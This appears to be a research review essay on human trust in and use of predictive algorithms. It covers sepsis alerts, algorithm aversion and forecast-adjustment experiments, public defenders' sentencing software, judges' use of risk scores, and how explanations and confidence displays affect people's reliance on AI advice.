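Epic released a second version of its model in November 2022, which each hospital trains on its own patients' data. The first version used the same formula everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUROC values between 0.82 and 0.92. But staff received a great many alerts, and few of them were true. The paper recommends that hospitals test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence unneeded alerts.

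A simple model can predict better than a more complex one. In the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, NEWS, a points score that staff can add up by hand, predicted deterioration slightly better than Epic's separate Deterioration Index (AUROC 0.829 against 0.808).

Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, reviewed eight studies of sepsis models and found that most used only past records. They concluded that hospitals need evidence that such systems consistently benefit patients before adopting them widely. But their review looked for studies of accuracy and left out those that only examined how hospitals put a model into use, so it is a poor guide to whether alerts help patients.

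Epic's model has done better in at least one randomised trial. MetroHealth, a US health system that treats many poor patients, randomly assigned patients to standard sepsis care with or without the model's warnings. Doctors and pharmacists responded to the alerts as a team. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an Epic executive said that patients' outcomes improved and that the alerts were fairly unobtrusive. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of benefit than the TREWS comparisons, although the account comes from the company that sells the model. The trial tested the alerts together with the team that answered them, so the model might do little in a hospital that only switched the alerts on.

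## Forecasting algorithms that users may adjust

Psychologists have compared people who can adjust an algorithm's forecasts with people who cannot, using algorithms that predict figures such as a student's exam result or the number of bicycles people will hire. They found that many more people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its forecasts, even slightly. These changes often make the forecasts a little worse, but people can still end up with better forecasts overall because fewer of them rely on their own, much less accurate judgement. Researchers did not make this comparison for TREWS, whose alerts doctors could dismiss, or for Auto-GCAS, which pilots could override.

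### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

Algorithm aversion means choosing human judgement over an algorithm that performs better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named this tendency and tested whether seeing the algorithm make mistakes causes it. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also describe a softer form, in which people prefer a human without clear evidence of which performs better.

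In the first of five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how each had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made its predictions from the same details. In a practice round of 15 applicants, some people learned how well the model had done, some learned how well they had done themselves, and some learned both. A fourth group skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

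The model's forecasts were off by 22 percentiles on average and people's by 27, so people would have earned $1.78 using the model and $1.38 using their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, although their errors in that task were nearly twice the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so attachment to one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

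Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of results, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Even people who had seen the model do better were less likely to choose it than people who had not seen it perform, though this difference was not significant in one of the four experiments that tested it.

Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it, whereas seeing human errors did not consistently lower confidence in the human. Unrealistic expectations explain some of this. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to place 17 themselves. The true averages were 6 for the model and 2 for people. Those who had seen both sets of results expected about half as many, 16 from the model and 9 from themselves, so they had noticed that both forecasters were worse than one might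 hope. However, they had less confidence in the model than people who had seen nothing (3.36 against 3.75 on a five-point scale), while their confidence in themselves was almost the same (2.90 against 2.92).

Some loss of confidence in the model was therefore reasonable. The mistake was to choose the worse forecaster afterwards.

People also thought they were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect to correct her own errors but not expect the model to correct its errors. There was little sign of such learning in the first experiment. People who saw both sets of results erred by 26.7 percentiles in the practice round, and the average error for all participants in the paid round was 26.6.

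In the milk plant, operators' use of the automatic pump depended on their trust in it minus their confidence in their own skill. One of the 2015 experiments fits that rule. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some people for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, which made success easier. These people were more confident in their own forecasts than other participants were in theirs (3.20 against 2.67 out of 5) and about as confident as the others in the model's, and they chose the model less often. Across all five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

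*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported a seemingly opposite result. In six experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The two findings can both be right, because people in the 2015 experiments did not start out averse to algorithms. Most were willing to use the model if they had not seen how it performed.

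### The right to change a forecast

The 2015 experiments forced people to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; journal publication 2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey relaxed this rule. People in their experiments used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to forecast how the student had ranked on a mathematics test. They learned in advance that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most had to decide before starting whether to use the model or rely entirely on their own judgment.

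In the first experiment, with 288 people in a laboratory, one group could not change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. A second group could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace any 10 of the 20 forecasts. A fourth group did not choose whether to use the model, but saw all its forecasts and could rely on them as much or as little as they liked.

The second experiment varied how far 816 online participants could adjust each forecast. An earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* also reports an online experiment in which 1,040 people did the airline task.

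| Experiment | Chose the model when they could not change it | Chose the model when they could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test, laboratory | 32% | 76% (each forecast by up to 10 percentiles); 73% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts) |
| Mathematics test, online | 47% | 71% (by up to 10 percentiles); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (by up to 5 ranks); 77% (any 10 of the 20 forecasts) |

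About as many people chose to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. This is surprising, because 2 percentiles can hardly matter when the model is off by 17.5 on average. People did not even use all the freedom they had, moving forecasts by an average of 5 percentiles when allowed 10 and 1.3 when allowed 2. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control but care much less about how much. They did not test limits below 2 percentiles, so it is unclear how small an adjustment would still persuade people to use the model.

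In both mathematics experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than people who could not, because more of them used it. But in the airline experiment, people who could replace ten forecasts were no more accurate than those who could change none. They used the model far more often but changed its forecasts by a large amount, and those who declined the model made especially poor forecasts on their own. This experiment, which the final version of the paper left out of its main text, suggests that higher adoption does not guarantee better results.

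A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether they would keep using the model. For the first ten forecasts, some people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, some could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and some could adjust them freely. After learning how large their errors had been, they chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some way. Those who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with their method, and 30% chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. This comparison is not entirely fair, because people who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own and so did not find out how inaccurate their own judgment was.

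The draft also concluded that people forgive errors more easily when they can adjust the forecasts. After people saw the results, satisfaction fell only among those who had been forced to use the model unchanged. The final version dropped this conclusion because people had read about other methods before giving their second rating, which might have changed their answers. The third experiment therefore shows that people will keep using an adjustable algorithm after it errs, but it does not show that control makes them more tolerant of errors.

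Forecasts were more accurate when adjustments were limited. In the second round, people who moved the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, about the same as those who used it unchanged (18.2). People who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and people who forecast alone by 24.5. People chose their own methods, so these groups may also have differed in skill or effort. But people offered limited adjustments, including those who declined the option, also did better overall than people offered unlimited adjustments. This is stronger evidence because Dietvorst and colleagues assigned the options at random.

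A further experiment suggests that the effect is not specific to algorithms. Some participants could use the model's forecasts, and others could use those of an earlier participant. Both groups learned that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used the model's from 46% to 69%, and the share who used the other person's from 21% to 41%. With or without this control, people were more willing to use the model. Some of what looks like algorithm aversion is probably a reluctance to give up one's own judgement to anyone.

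### Bicycle hire: adjustment against transparency

People in these experiments knew how accurate the model was but not how it reached its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the choice between using the model and forecasting alone. They tested whether showing people how the model worked would make it more acceptable, or even make the right to adjust its forecasts unnecessary. They published their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

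The 280 participants forecast how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour. They knew the time of day, type of day, temperature, humidity, wind speed and general weather. Hourly hires ranged from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190. Participants learned that a model using the same facts was off by 80 bicycles on average, and they could earn up to £5 for accurate forecasts.

Bohlen and colleagues used a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each fact:

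forecast = starting value + effect of time + effect of temperature + … + effect of weather

In an invented example with a starting value of 190 bicycles, a weekday rush hour might add 200, a cold morning might subtract 60 and rain another 80, which gives a forecast of 250. Because the effects don't depend on each other, a designer can draw each one as a simple graph, and six graphs show everything the model does. About half the participants saw these graphs before they started.

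Each participant also had one of three levels of control. Some chose between forecasting alone and using the model's forecasts unchanged. Others had the same choice but could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles. The rest saw all the model's forecasts and could change them freely, so they did not have to choose.

| | People | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Could not change forecasts | 92 | 47 (51.1%) |
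| Could change them by up to 50 | 88 | 65 (73.9%) |
| Did not see how the model worked | 83 | 50 (60.2%) |
| Saw how the model worked | 97 | 62 (63.9%) |

The first two rows and the last two divide the same 180 people in different ways. Allowing adjustments raised use of the model by 23 percentage points, close to the increase in the earlier online experiments. Showing people how the model worked raised use by less than 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

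The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of transparency. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts in the table, runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 18. Participants saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and Bohlen and colleagues did not check whether anyone studied them. The graphs also described the model in general and did not explain individual forecasts. A later section covers experiments that tested other kinds of transparency.

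The average errors, in bicycles per forecast, fell as control increased:

| | Saw how the model worked | Did not see | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not change forecasts | 122 | 137 | 128 |
| Could change them by up to 50 | 106 | 113 | 110 |
| Could change them freely | 97 | 103 | 100 |

People who could adjust the model did significantly better than people who could not, but the difference between limited and free adjustment could be due to chance. At each level of control, people who had seen the graphs made smaller errors. This difference was not significant either, and Bohlen and colleagues estimate that reliably detecting an effect this small would have required about 1,300 participants. The benefit of adjustment did not seem to depend on whether people had seen the graphs.

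Free adjustment produced the lowest average error here, although it did worse than limited adjustment in the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. One likely reason is that everyone in the free group had to see the model's forecasts. Even a sceptic who sees a forecast of 250 will probably not guess 600. In the limited group, about a quarter of people forecast without the model and could make very large errors. An organisation that wants better forecasts might therefore do well to show everyone the algorithm's forecast without first asking them to commit to it.

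### What adjustment costs and what it gains

Even the group that could adjust the model's forecasts freely erred by 100 bicycles on average, while the model erred by about 80. Most people would have been more accurate if they had left its forecasts unchanged. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much accuracy people lost by adjusting the forecasts and how much they gained by using the model more.

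In the group that could not change forecasts, 51.1% used the model, with an error of 80. The other 48.9% forecast alone, with an unknown error A. The group's average error was 128.3, so:

0.511 × 80 + 0.489 × A = 128.3, which gives A ≈ 179

In the group that could make limited changes, 26.1% forecast alone. If they also erred by 179 on average, the error C of those who used and adjusted the model follows from the group's average of 109.5:

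0.739 × C + 0.261 × 179 = 109.5, which gives C ≈ 85

Adjustment would have raised the error of each person already using the model by about 5 bicycles per forecast, and lowered the error of each person who gave up forecasting alone by about 94. Averaged over the whole group, the 51.1% who would have used the model anyway add about 2.6 bicycles to the error, and the additional 22.8% who used it remove about 21.4. The net reduction of 18.8 matches the fall in the average error from 128.3 to 109.5. On these figures, the average error of people who adjusted the model could have been as high as 110 before allowing adjustment did more harm than good.

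One of this calculation's two assumptions is that people who forecast alone were equally accurate in both groups. Those who turn down even an adjustable model may be less careful, as the draft by Dietvorst and colleagues suggests for the airline task. If they erred by 200 instead of 179, the error of those who adjusted the model would be about 77, lower than the model's own.

The other assumption is that the model's error on the 20 test forecasts was 80, its average over a larger dataset. If the true figure was 90, people forecasting alone would have erred by about 168 and those who adjusted the model's forecasts by about 89, again slightly better than the model. The experiment is therefore good evidence that higher adoption improved accuracy, but it can't show whether the adjustments made the forecasts less accurate.

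Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and 67 of those had access to its forecasts. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can find and correct the model's weaknesses. But luck could explain much of the result, because small random changes to the model's 20 forecasts will sometimes improve them, while people who forecast alone are usually too inaccurate to beat the model by chance.

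### When human involvement only lowers accuracy

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found that human involvement increased the use of an algorithm but reduced accuracy. They gave the same mathematics-test task to 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students at a technical university. Participants chose between the model and another person, rather than between the model and their own forecasts, and learned that the two were equally accurate. One group had to submit the forecast they received, while the other could change it as much as they wanted.

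People chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they could not change its forecasts, and letting them adjust the forecasts raised this by 7 percentage points. The average error was 17.4 percentiles without adjustments and 18.0 with them, a small but statistically significant difference.

This is consistent with the bicycle experiment. Sele and Chugunova had selected human forecasts that differed from the algorithm's by at most two percentiles, so switching to the algorithm could not improve accuracy. The only effect left was the accuracy lost through adjustment. In the bicycle experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was a person's own forecast, which was much less accurate. Employers and regulators therefore need to know what people would do without the algorithm before they can tell whether a right to adjust will help.

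Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts did not safeguard against large errors. People adjusted 64% of the more accurate forecasts but only 60% of the least accurate quarter, which were wrong by at least 26 percentiles. When they adjusted a forecast, they moved the more accurate ones by 11.3 percentiles and the worst ones by 9.6. Yet most participants thought a person should almost always supervise algorithms that make important decisions.

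People in this task had little chance of spotting the worst forecasts, because they had only the data the model used. If a student's profile suggests an average result but he comes near the top, nothing in the profile reveals the error. Air traffic controllers and doctors had other evidence, such as the radar display or the patient. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies in which experts reduced errors when they made large changes to forecasts, but not when they made small ones. Such experts may know about a sales promotion that is missing from the data. Limiting them to small adjustments would then block the changes that help.

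The forecasting experiments described here recruited students and paid online participants, who made forecasts for small bonuses. Professionals may know more, but they may also be more confident and adjust an algorithm's forecasts more often than they should.

### Control over how the algorithm works

Changing a forecast gives the user control over the outcome. Users can also control the process, for example by choosing how developers build the algorithm or which factors it weighs most heavily. Cheng and Chouldechova compared the two kinds of control in 2023. Bohlen and colleagues cite this work for the idea that letting people choose the training algorithm, the method by which a model learns from data, can reduce aversion.

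Process control, which lets users choose how an algorithm is trained, could avoid some of the accuracy lost when users adjust its forecasts. A user who picks one of two good training methods can't make individual forecasts worse afterwards, but a bad choice of method affects every later forecast.

Control can also make a system seem better than it is. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) describes an earlier study of software that recommends academic papers to cite. Users who could change the weights behind the recommendations considered the same recommendations more relevant. They also tended to accept recommendations right after making a change. This is good for adoption but a problem for calibrated trust if the recommendations have not improved. Other studies reviewed in the paper found that more control takes more mental effort, which can lead people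 to stop using it.

### Asking users to correct mistakes

Many AI systems ask users to correct their output so that developers can improve the systems. The right to adjust a forecast can raise trust, but Honeycutt and colleagues report that asking users for corrections can lower it, at least when the corrections have a clear right answer. Their new experiments support this only weakly.

In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 images in three rounds. They believed an AI system had drawn boxes around the human faces, but the researchers had drawn them and made 80% of the results correct in every round. In half of the conditions, people only had to mark each result as right or wrong. In the others, they also had to delete wrong boxes and draw the missing ones. With both kinds of task, some people believed the system was learning from their answers between rounds.

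People who corrected the boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse over time. Their trust ratings and accuracy estimates did not differ significantly from those of people who only marked results. An earlier experiment by the same team provides clearer evidence that corrections reduce trust, and the new one reused some of its data. Believing that the system was learning made no significant difference.

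The next two experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used software that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. Some people gave no feedback, some corrected the subject, and some also changed the list of five words that had most influenced the software's decision. The type of feedback, or its absence, had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy. People in all groups thought the software became more accurate from the first round to the last, although its accuracy was again fixed at 80%.

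Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that drawing a missing box makes people dwell on an obvious mistake, while choosing the most relevant words lets them bring the system closer to their own way of thinking. This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it because the tasks also differed in difficulty and in the kind of material, and the subject of each passage had a clear right answer, just as the faces did.

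Their explanation would also help reconcile these results with the forecasting experiments. Someone who changes a forecast from 250 bicycles to 220 doesn't yet know whether the model was wrong, and the change may earn her more money. By contrast, drawing a box around a face the system missed is extra work, and the user does it just after seeing the system fail.

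## Sentencing predictions that public defenders did not use

In most of the forecasting experiments, people had to choose between a model's forecasts and their own before they could start, but at work they can just never open the software. When researchers gave sentence predictions to US public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, the defenders used the software too rarely for anyone to measure its effect on sentences (Abrams, Collopy and colleagues, 2026, *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*). Yet interest had been strong beforehand, and the model predicted sentences better than the defenders did in a quiz.

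### A tool for judging plea offers

Most US criminal cases end in a guilty plea. In Virginia, about 88% of felony convictions came from guilty pleas, according to figures in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019). The prosecutor often offers a deal, and the defender has to advise her client whether it is a good one. To do that, she needs some idea of what sentences similar defendants usually get.

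*Would You Be A Tool To Validate A Tool?* (Simple Justice, January 2016), a post on a criminal defence lawyer's blog, reprinted an email in which the economist David Abrams asked a public defender's office to test software that predicts sentences. Abrams thought the software would be especially useful to inexperienced lawyers and could help a lawyer show a sceptical client that a plea offer was good.

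Zhao, a student who worked for Abrams, describes what appears to be the same experiment, a year-long pilot at the Las Vegas public defender's office. The model predicted the chance of incarceration and the length of the sentence from the client's offence, criminal history and age, and from which judge was hearing the case. The researchers randomly chose which lawyers and cases would get predictions, and lawyers looked up the predictions on a password-protected website.

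A randomized trial can't reveal a tool's effect if hardly anyone uses it. Suppose the software shortened sentences by 10% whenever a lawyer used it, but lawyers used it in one case in twenty. Clients whose lawyers had access would then get sentences only 0.5% shorter on average than other clients, and ordinary variation between cases would hide the difference.

### Routine, doubt and ethics

Abrams and colleagues interviewed the lawyers and found that they needed strong reasons to adopt new technology, partly out of habit and partly because they doubted it would help. Expressing interest in a tool takes little effort, but using this one meant remembering to visit a separate website while handling a heavy caseload. By contrast, the sepsis alerts at Johns Hopkins appeared in the patient list that clinicians already had open, and Auto-GCAS needed no action from pilots.

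The lawyers' doubt about the benefit may have been partly right, even though the model was more accurate. Suppose a prosecutor offers 24 months. If the lawyer thinks similar clients usually get 36 months and the model predicts 30, the offer looks good either way. The prediction would change her advice only if it were below 24 months, in which case she might push for a better deal. A quiz that measures the model's accuracy doesn't measure how often its predictions would change what a lawyer does.

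Defenders report practical obstacles to using newer AI tools too. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, found that cost and restrictive office norms held back adoption. Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Why Public Defense Should Incorporate AI Carefully*, interviewed 17 defenders and listed AI's tendency to invent facts among the common barriers.

The design of the sentencing model also raised ethical questions, such as whether to include race. Abrams and colleagues say such questions can reduce trust and use. If judges sentence black defendants more harshly, a model that leaves race out will predict sentences that are too short for them. Including race makes the predictions more accurate, but it also leads lawyers to expect worse outcomes for black clients, who may then accept worse deals. The ACLU's *What if Algorithms Worked For Accused People,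 Instead of Against Them?* describes a similar model built to help defenders, and treats the choice of which sentences to flag as severe as a policy decision by its designers.

A post on Simple Justice objected to the experiment itself, arguing that a lawyer's duty is to her client, so she can't let an untested tool influence a decision that might send him to prison for decades. A lawyer replied in the comments that a model can draw on many more cases than one lawyer's experience covers. The objection has some force against trying the tool on live cases but less against the tool itself, because researchers can check a model's accuracy on old cases without putting anyone at risk.

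### When to discount a model that lacks your information

Some of the defenders distrusted the model because it lacked information they had. A defender may know, for example, that her client has found work, that a witness is unreliable, or that the prosecutor is in a hurry to settle. Whether she should discount the prediction depends on how much such facts affect the sentence and how well she can judge their effect.

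*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in criminal courts, divides what influences a human forecaster into three parts. The first is the recorded facts that the model also has. The second is relevant facts that the model lacks, which make the person's forecasts more accurate. The third is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner, which makes them less accurate.

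An invented example shows how these trade off. Suppose the model's predictions are typically off by 12 months, and facts known only to the lawyer typically move a sentence by 5 months in one direction or the other. If she could judge their effect perfectly, she would remove that part of the error. But her judgement has an error of its own. When errors are unrelated, their squares add up, so:

(error after adjusting)² = 12² − 5² + (error in judging the private facts)²

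Adjusting the prediction therefore helps only if she misjudges the effect of her private facts by less than 5 months. If she ignores the model, she also has to weigh the recorded facts herself. Suppose that adds another 10 months of error.

| What the lawyer does | Typical error in months |
|---|---|
| Uses the prediction unchanged | 12.0 |
| Adjusts it, misjudging her private facts by 3 months | 11.3 |
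| Adjusts it, misjudging them by 8 months | 13.5 |
| Misjudges them by 8 months, but makes only 28% of the adjustment she has in mind | 11.7 |
| Ignores the prediction, misjudging her private facts by 3 months | 15.1 |

The lawyer in the last row has real information and judges it well, but she would still do better with the model. Ignoring the model would be the right choice only if her private facts changed sentences by more than about 10.4 months. The fourth row suggests that a lawyer who is unsure of her judgement should adjust the prediction in the direction her private facts indicate, but not very far.

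Private facts are also less useful than they seem, because the model was trained on data from past defendants, some of whom also had jobs and sick parents. Its prediction is an average over such people, so a fact matters only to the extent that it sets this client apart from others with the same record and charge. The case for overriding the model is strongest when a fact is rare and decisive. For example, if the prosecutor has already agreed to drop the most serious charge, the prediction is still based on a charge that the client won't be sentenced for.

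In the quiz, the lawyers saw only the model's inputs. Their lower accuracy shows that the model weighed those facts better than they did. This advantage corresponds to the 10 months in the example. The quiz doesn't show that the model would still have been more accurate if the lawyers had known their clients. But it may also have helped the lawyers in one way, since Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that experiments of this kind spare people the irrelevant details that confuse them in real cases.

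The best evidence on private information comes from bail judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial and have information about them that an algorithm lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in one US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When judges overrode them, 10% did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse, with most choosing no better than chance.

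According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the successful judges were less likely to release defendants when the case involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The unsuccessful ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. So both groups had private information, but they seem to have differed in which facts they acted on. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful group was about six people.

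Defenders might do better than most of these judges. They learn every client's sentence, whereas a judge never finds out what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A defender who has appeared before the same judge for ten years may also know that judge well. But nobody has tested whether defenders do better. Their confidence is weak evidence, since the bail judges presumably also thought they had good reasons for their overrides.

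### Mistakes that look stupid

Missing information can also damage trust, because it can make a good model err where a person wouldn't. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids* (Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, 2006), people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. The aid failed only on difficult trials for some people, only on easy trials for others, and on both for the rest. People who saw it fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, and their performance suffered.

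A lawyer can sometimes easily predict a sentence that the model cannot, because she has facts the model was not given. If a client has agreed to testify against someone else, his lawyer expects a short sentence, but a model given only his charge and record may predict years in prison. The lawyer would be right to ignore the prediction in cases like this one, but that doesn't mean the model is also wrong about ordinary clients, for whom it has most of the relevant facts.

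The public defenders used the software so little that few of them can have seen many of its errors. The common tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err therefore can't explain much of their low use.

### Judges who never looked

Judges in Pennsylvania ignored a different kind of prediction, for reasons that had less to do with trust. Their risk assessment tool estimates whether a defendant will offend again, not what sentence he will get. It adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions to give a score from 0 to 18.

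For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges in five counties after the state introduced the tool in July 2020. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Others called it "useless" or "a non-thing".

The tool's history explains much of this. Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a risk assessment in 2010, and the state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public comments on its drafts, mostly hostile and many about racial bias. In response, it removed the most disputed parts, including the score. Judges now see only the words "Additional Information" if a defendant is low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is meant to prompt the judge to order a background report on the defendant, but judges already had habits about when to order one, and nearly half found the reports unhelpful. A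 report can also take 60 days or more, and the defendant may have to wait in jail.

Many judges didn't know the tool existed or where to find it. One judge, who did not believe the county used it, phoned a supervisor during the interview. The pandemic had disrupted the commission's training, but training may not have helped much, since another judge was attending an online course while talking to Pruss.

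About half the judges worried that such tools ignore a defendant's humanity, and some mentioned racial bias, but these concerns usually came up only when Pruss asked further questions. Four judges were enthusiastic about risk assessment in general, but only one of them regularly consulted this tool. Pruss concludes that organisational problems explain its disuse better than distrust does. I think that is right about the judges, but public distrust still mattered indirectly, because the public's objections led the commission to remove the information that judges might have used.

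Pruss had campaigned against this kind of technology, and only 15 of the 86 judges she approached gave an interview. The commission's own data show that judges ordered reports as often after the tool arrived as before, which supports her main finding. Her account of their reasons depends on what they told her, and a judge may find it easier to call a tool useless than to admit not understanding it.

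### Scores that mattered less over time

Virginia's judges responded to risk scores at first. From July 2002, the state recommended that the lowest-risk quarter of eligible nonviolent offenders receive probation or a shorter jail term instead of the usual sentence. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just below the cutoff with nearly identical ones just above it. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of the offenders recommended for a lighter sentence got one.

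Judges appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac take this as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful, but sentencing records would show the same decline if judges had come to trust them less. In the 2024 journal version, they report no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

Many of the judges' departures from the tool reflected views about blame rather than disagreement about risk. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants, relative to older ones, by 15 percentage points, but the actual rise was 4 points. Other departures were harder to defend, as judges were also more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than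 towards black defendants with the same scores.

Judges can also follow a recommendation without trusting it more than their own judgement. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The results are consistent with the idea that a mistake has less serious consequences for the judge when there is a recommendation, because the judge can point to the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime.

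Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet sentences for rape fell on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest the same explanation, that a low score may have given judges enough political cover to be lenient. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

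## Explanations, confidence scores and track records compared

Judges in Pennsylvania saw little more than the words "Additional Information", and few used the risk tool behind them. Designers can also show users how a system works, why it gave a particular answer, its confidence in that answer and how often it has been right. In experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to follow a system's advice, but helped them reject bad advice only in some tasks. Confidence scores and results on similar past cases have worked somewhat better, although they also make people more likely to follow wrong advice that the system gives with high confidence.

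### More trust or better decisions

A display can improve people's decisions without helping them tell good advice from bad. Let p be the share of a system's advice that is right, a the share of right advice that the user accepts, and r the share of wrong advice that she corrects. Then:

share of correct decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Suppose 80% of the advice is right, and the user accepts 80% of the right advice and corrects 40% of the wrong advice. She makes the correct decision 72% of the time. If a reassuring display leads her to accept 90% of the right advice but correct only 30% of the wrong advice, her share of correct decisions rises to 78% because most of the advice is right. If only 40% of the advice were right, the same display would lower her share from 56% to 54%.

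A display that calibrates trust raises both the share of right advice a user accepts (a) and the share of wrong advice she corrects (r). If she accepted 90% of the right advice and corrected 50% of the wrong advice, she would be correct 82% of the time with the first system and 66% with the second. Many experiments do not measure decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that research on AI systems' written explanations still focuses on trust and dependence.

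### Knowing why a system errs

An early experiment showed that an explanation can make people trust automation too much. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who learned why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it was not reliable enough to justify this.

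An explanation of this kind can work as an excuse. A student who learns that an aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people may forgive its last error, much as F-16 pilots blamed faults on hardware, but its next answer will be no more accurate. The explanation would improve her decisions only if she used it to look more closely at photographs with deep shadows.

The amount of information matters too. In 2016, René Kizilcec studied an online course in which students graded each other's essays and software adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the grading less, unless they had read how the software corrected for biased graders. When he also showed them their classmates' original grades and the adjustment, the benefit of the explanation disappeared.

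### Models with visible workings

Many researchers hoped that people would make better use of a model simple enough to understand. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using randomised experiments with 3,800 people. The models made the same predictions, but only some participants could see how their model calculated them. The experiments also varied the number of inputs shown.

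People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded them. Someone following a model's calculations may not notice that a case is unusual. In the bicycle-hire experiment, graphs of a model's workings also did not significantly increase its use.

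*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) identifies a weakness in earlier studies that favoured explanations, which is that the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. Explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In the paper's own experiments, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone on every task, but explanations did not improve accuracy beyond what people gained from seeing the AI's confidence.

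### Fluent reasons for visual puzzles

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can write a plausible reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how such reasons affect people's decisions. Two of their three experiments used visual puzzles, in which people choose the image that completes a pattern.

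In the first study, 27 master's students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap showing which parts of the image most affected the AI's answer. The students were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation, even though the explanation did not make them more accurate.

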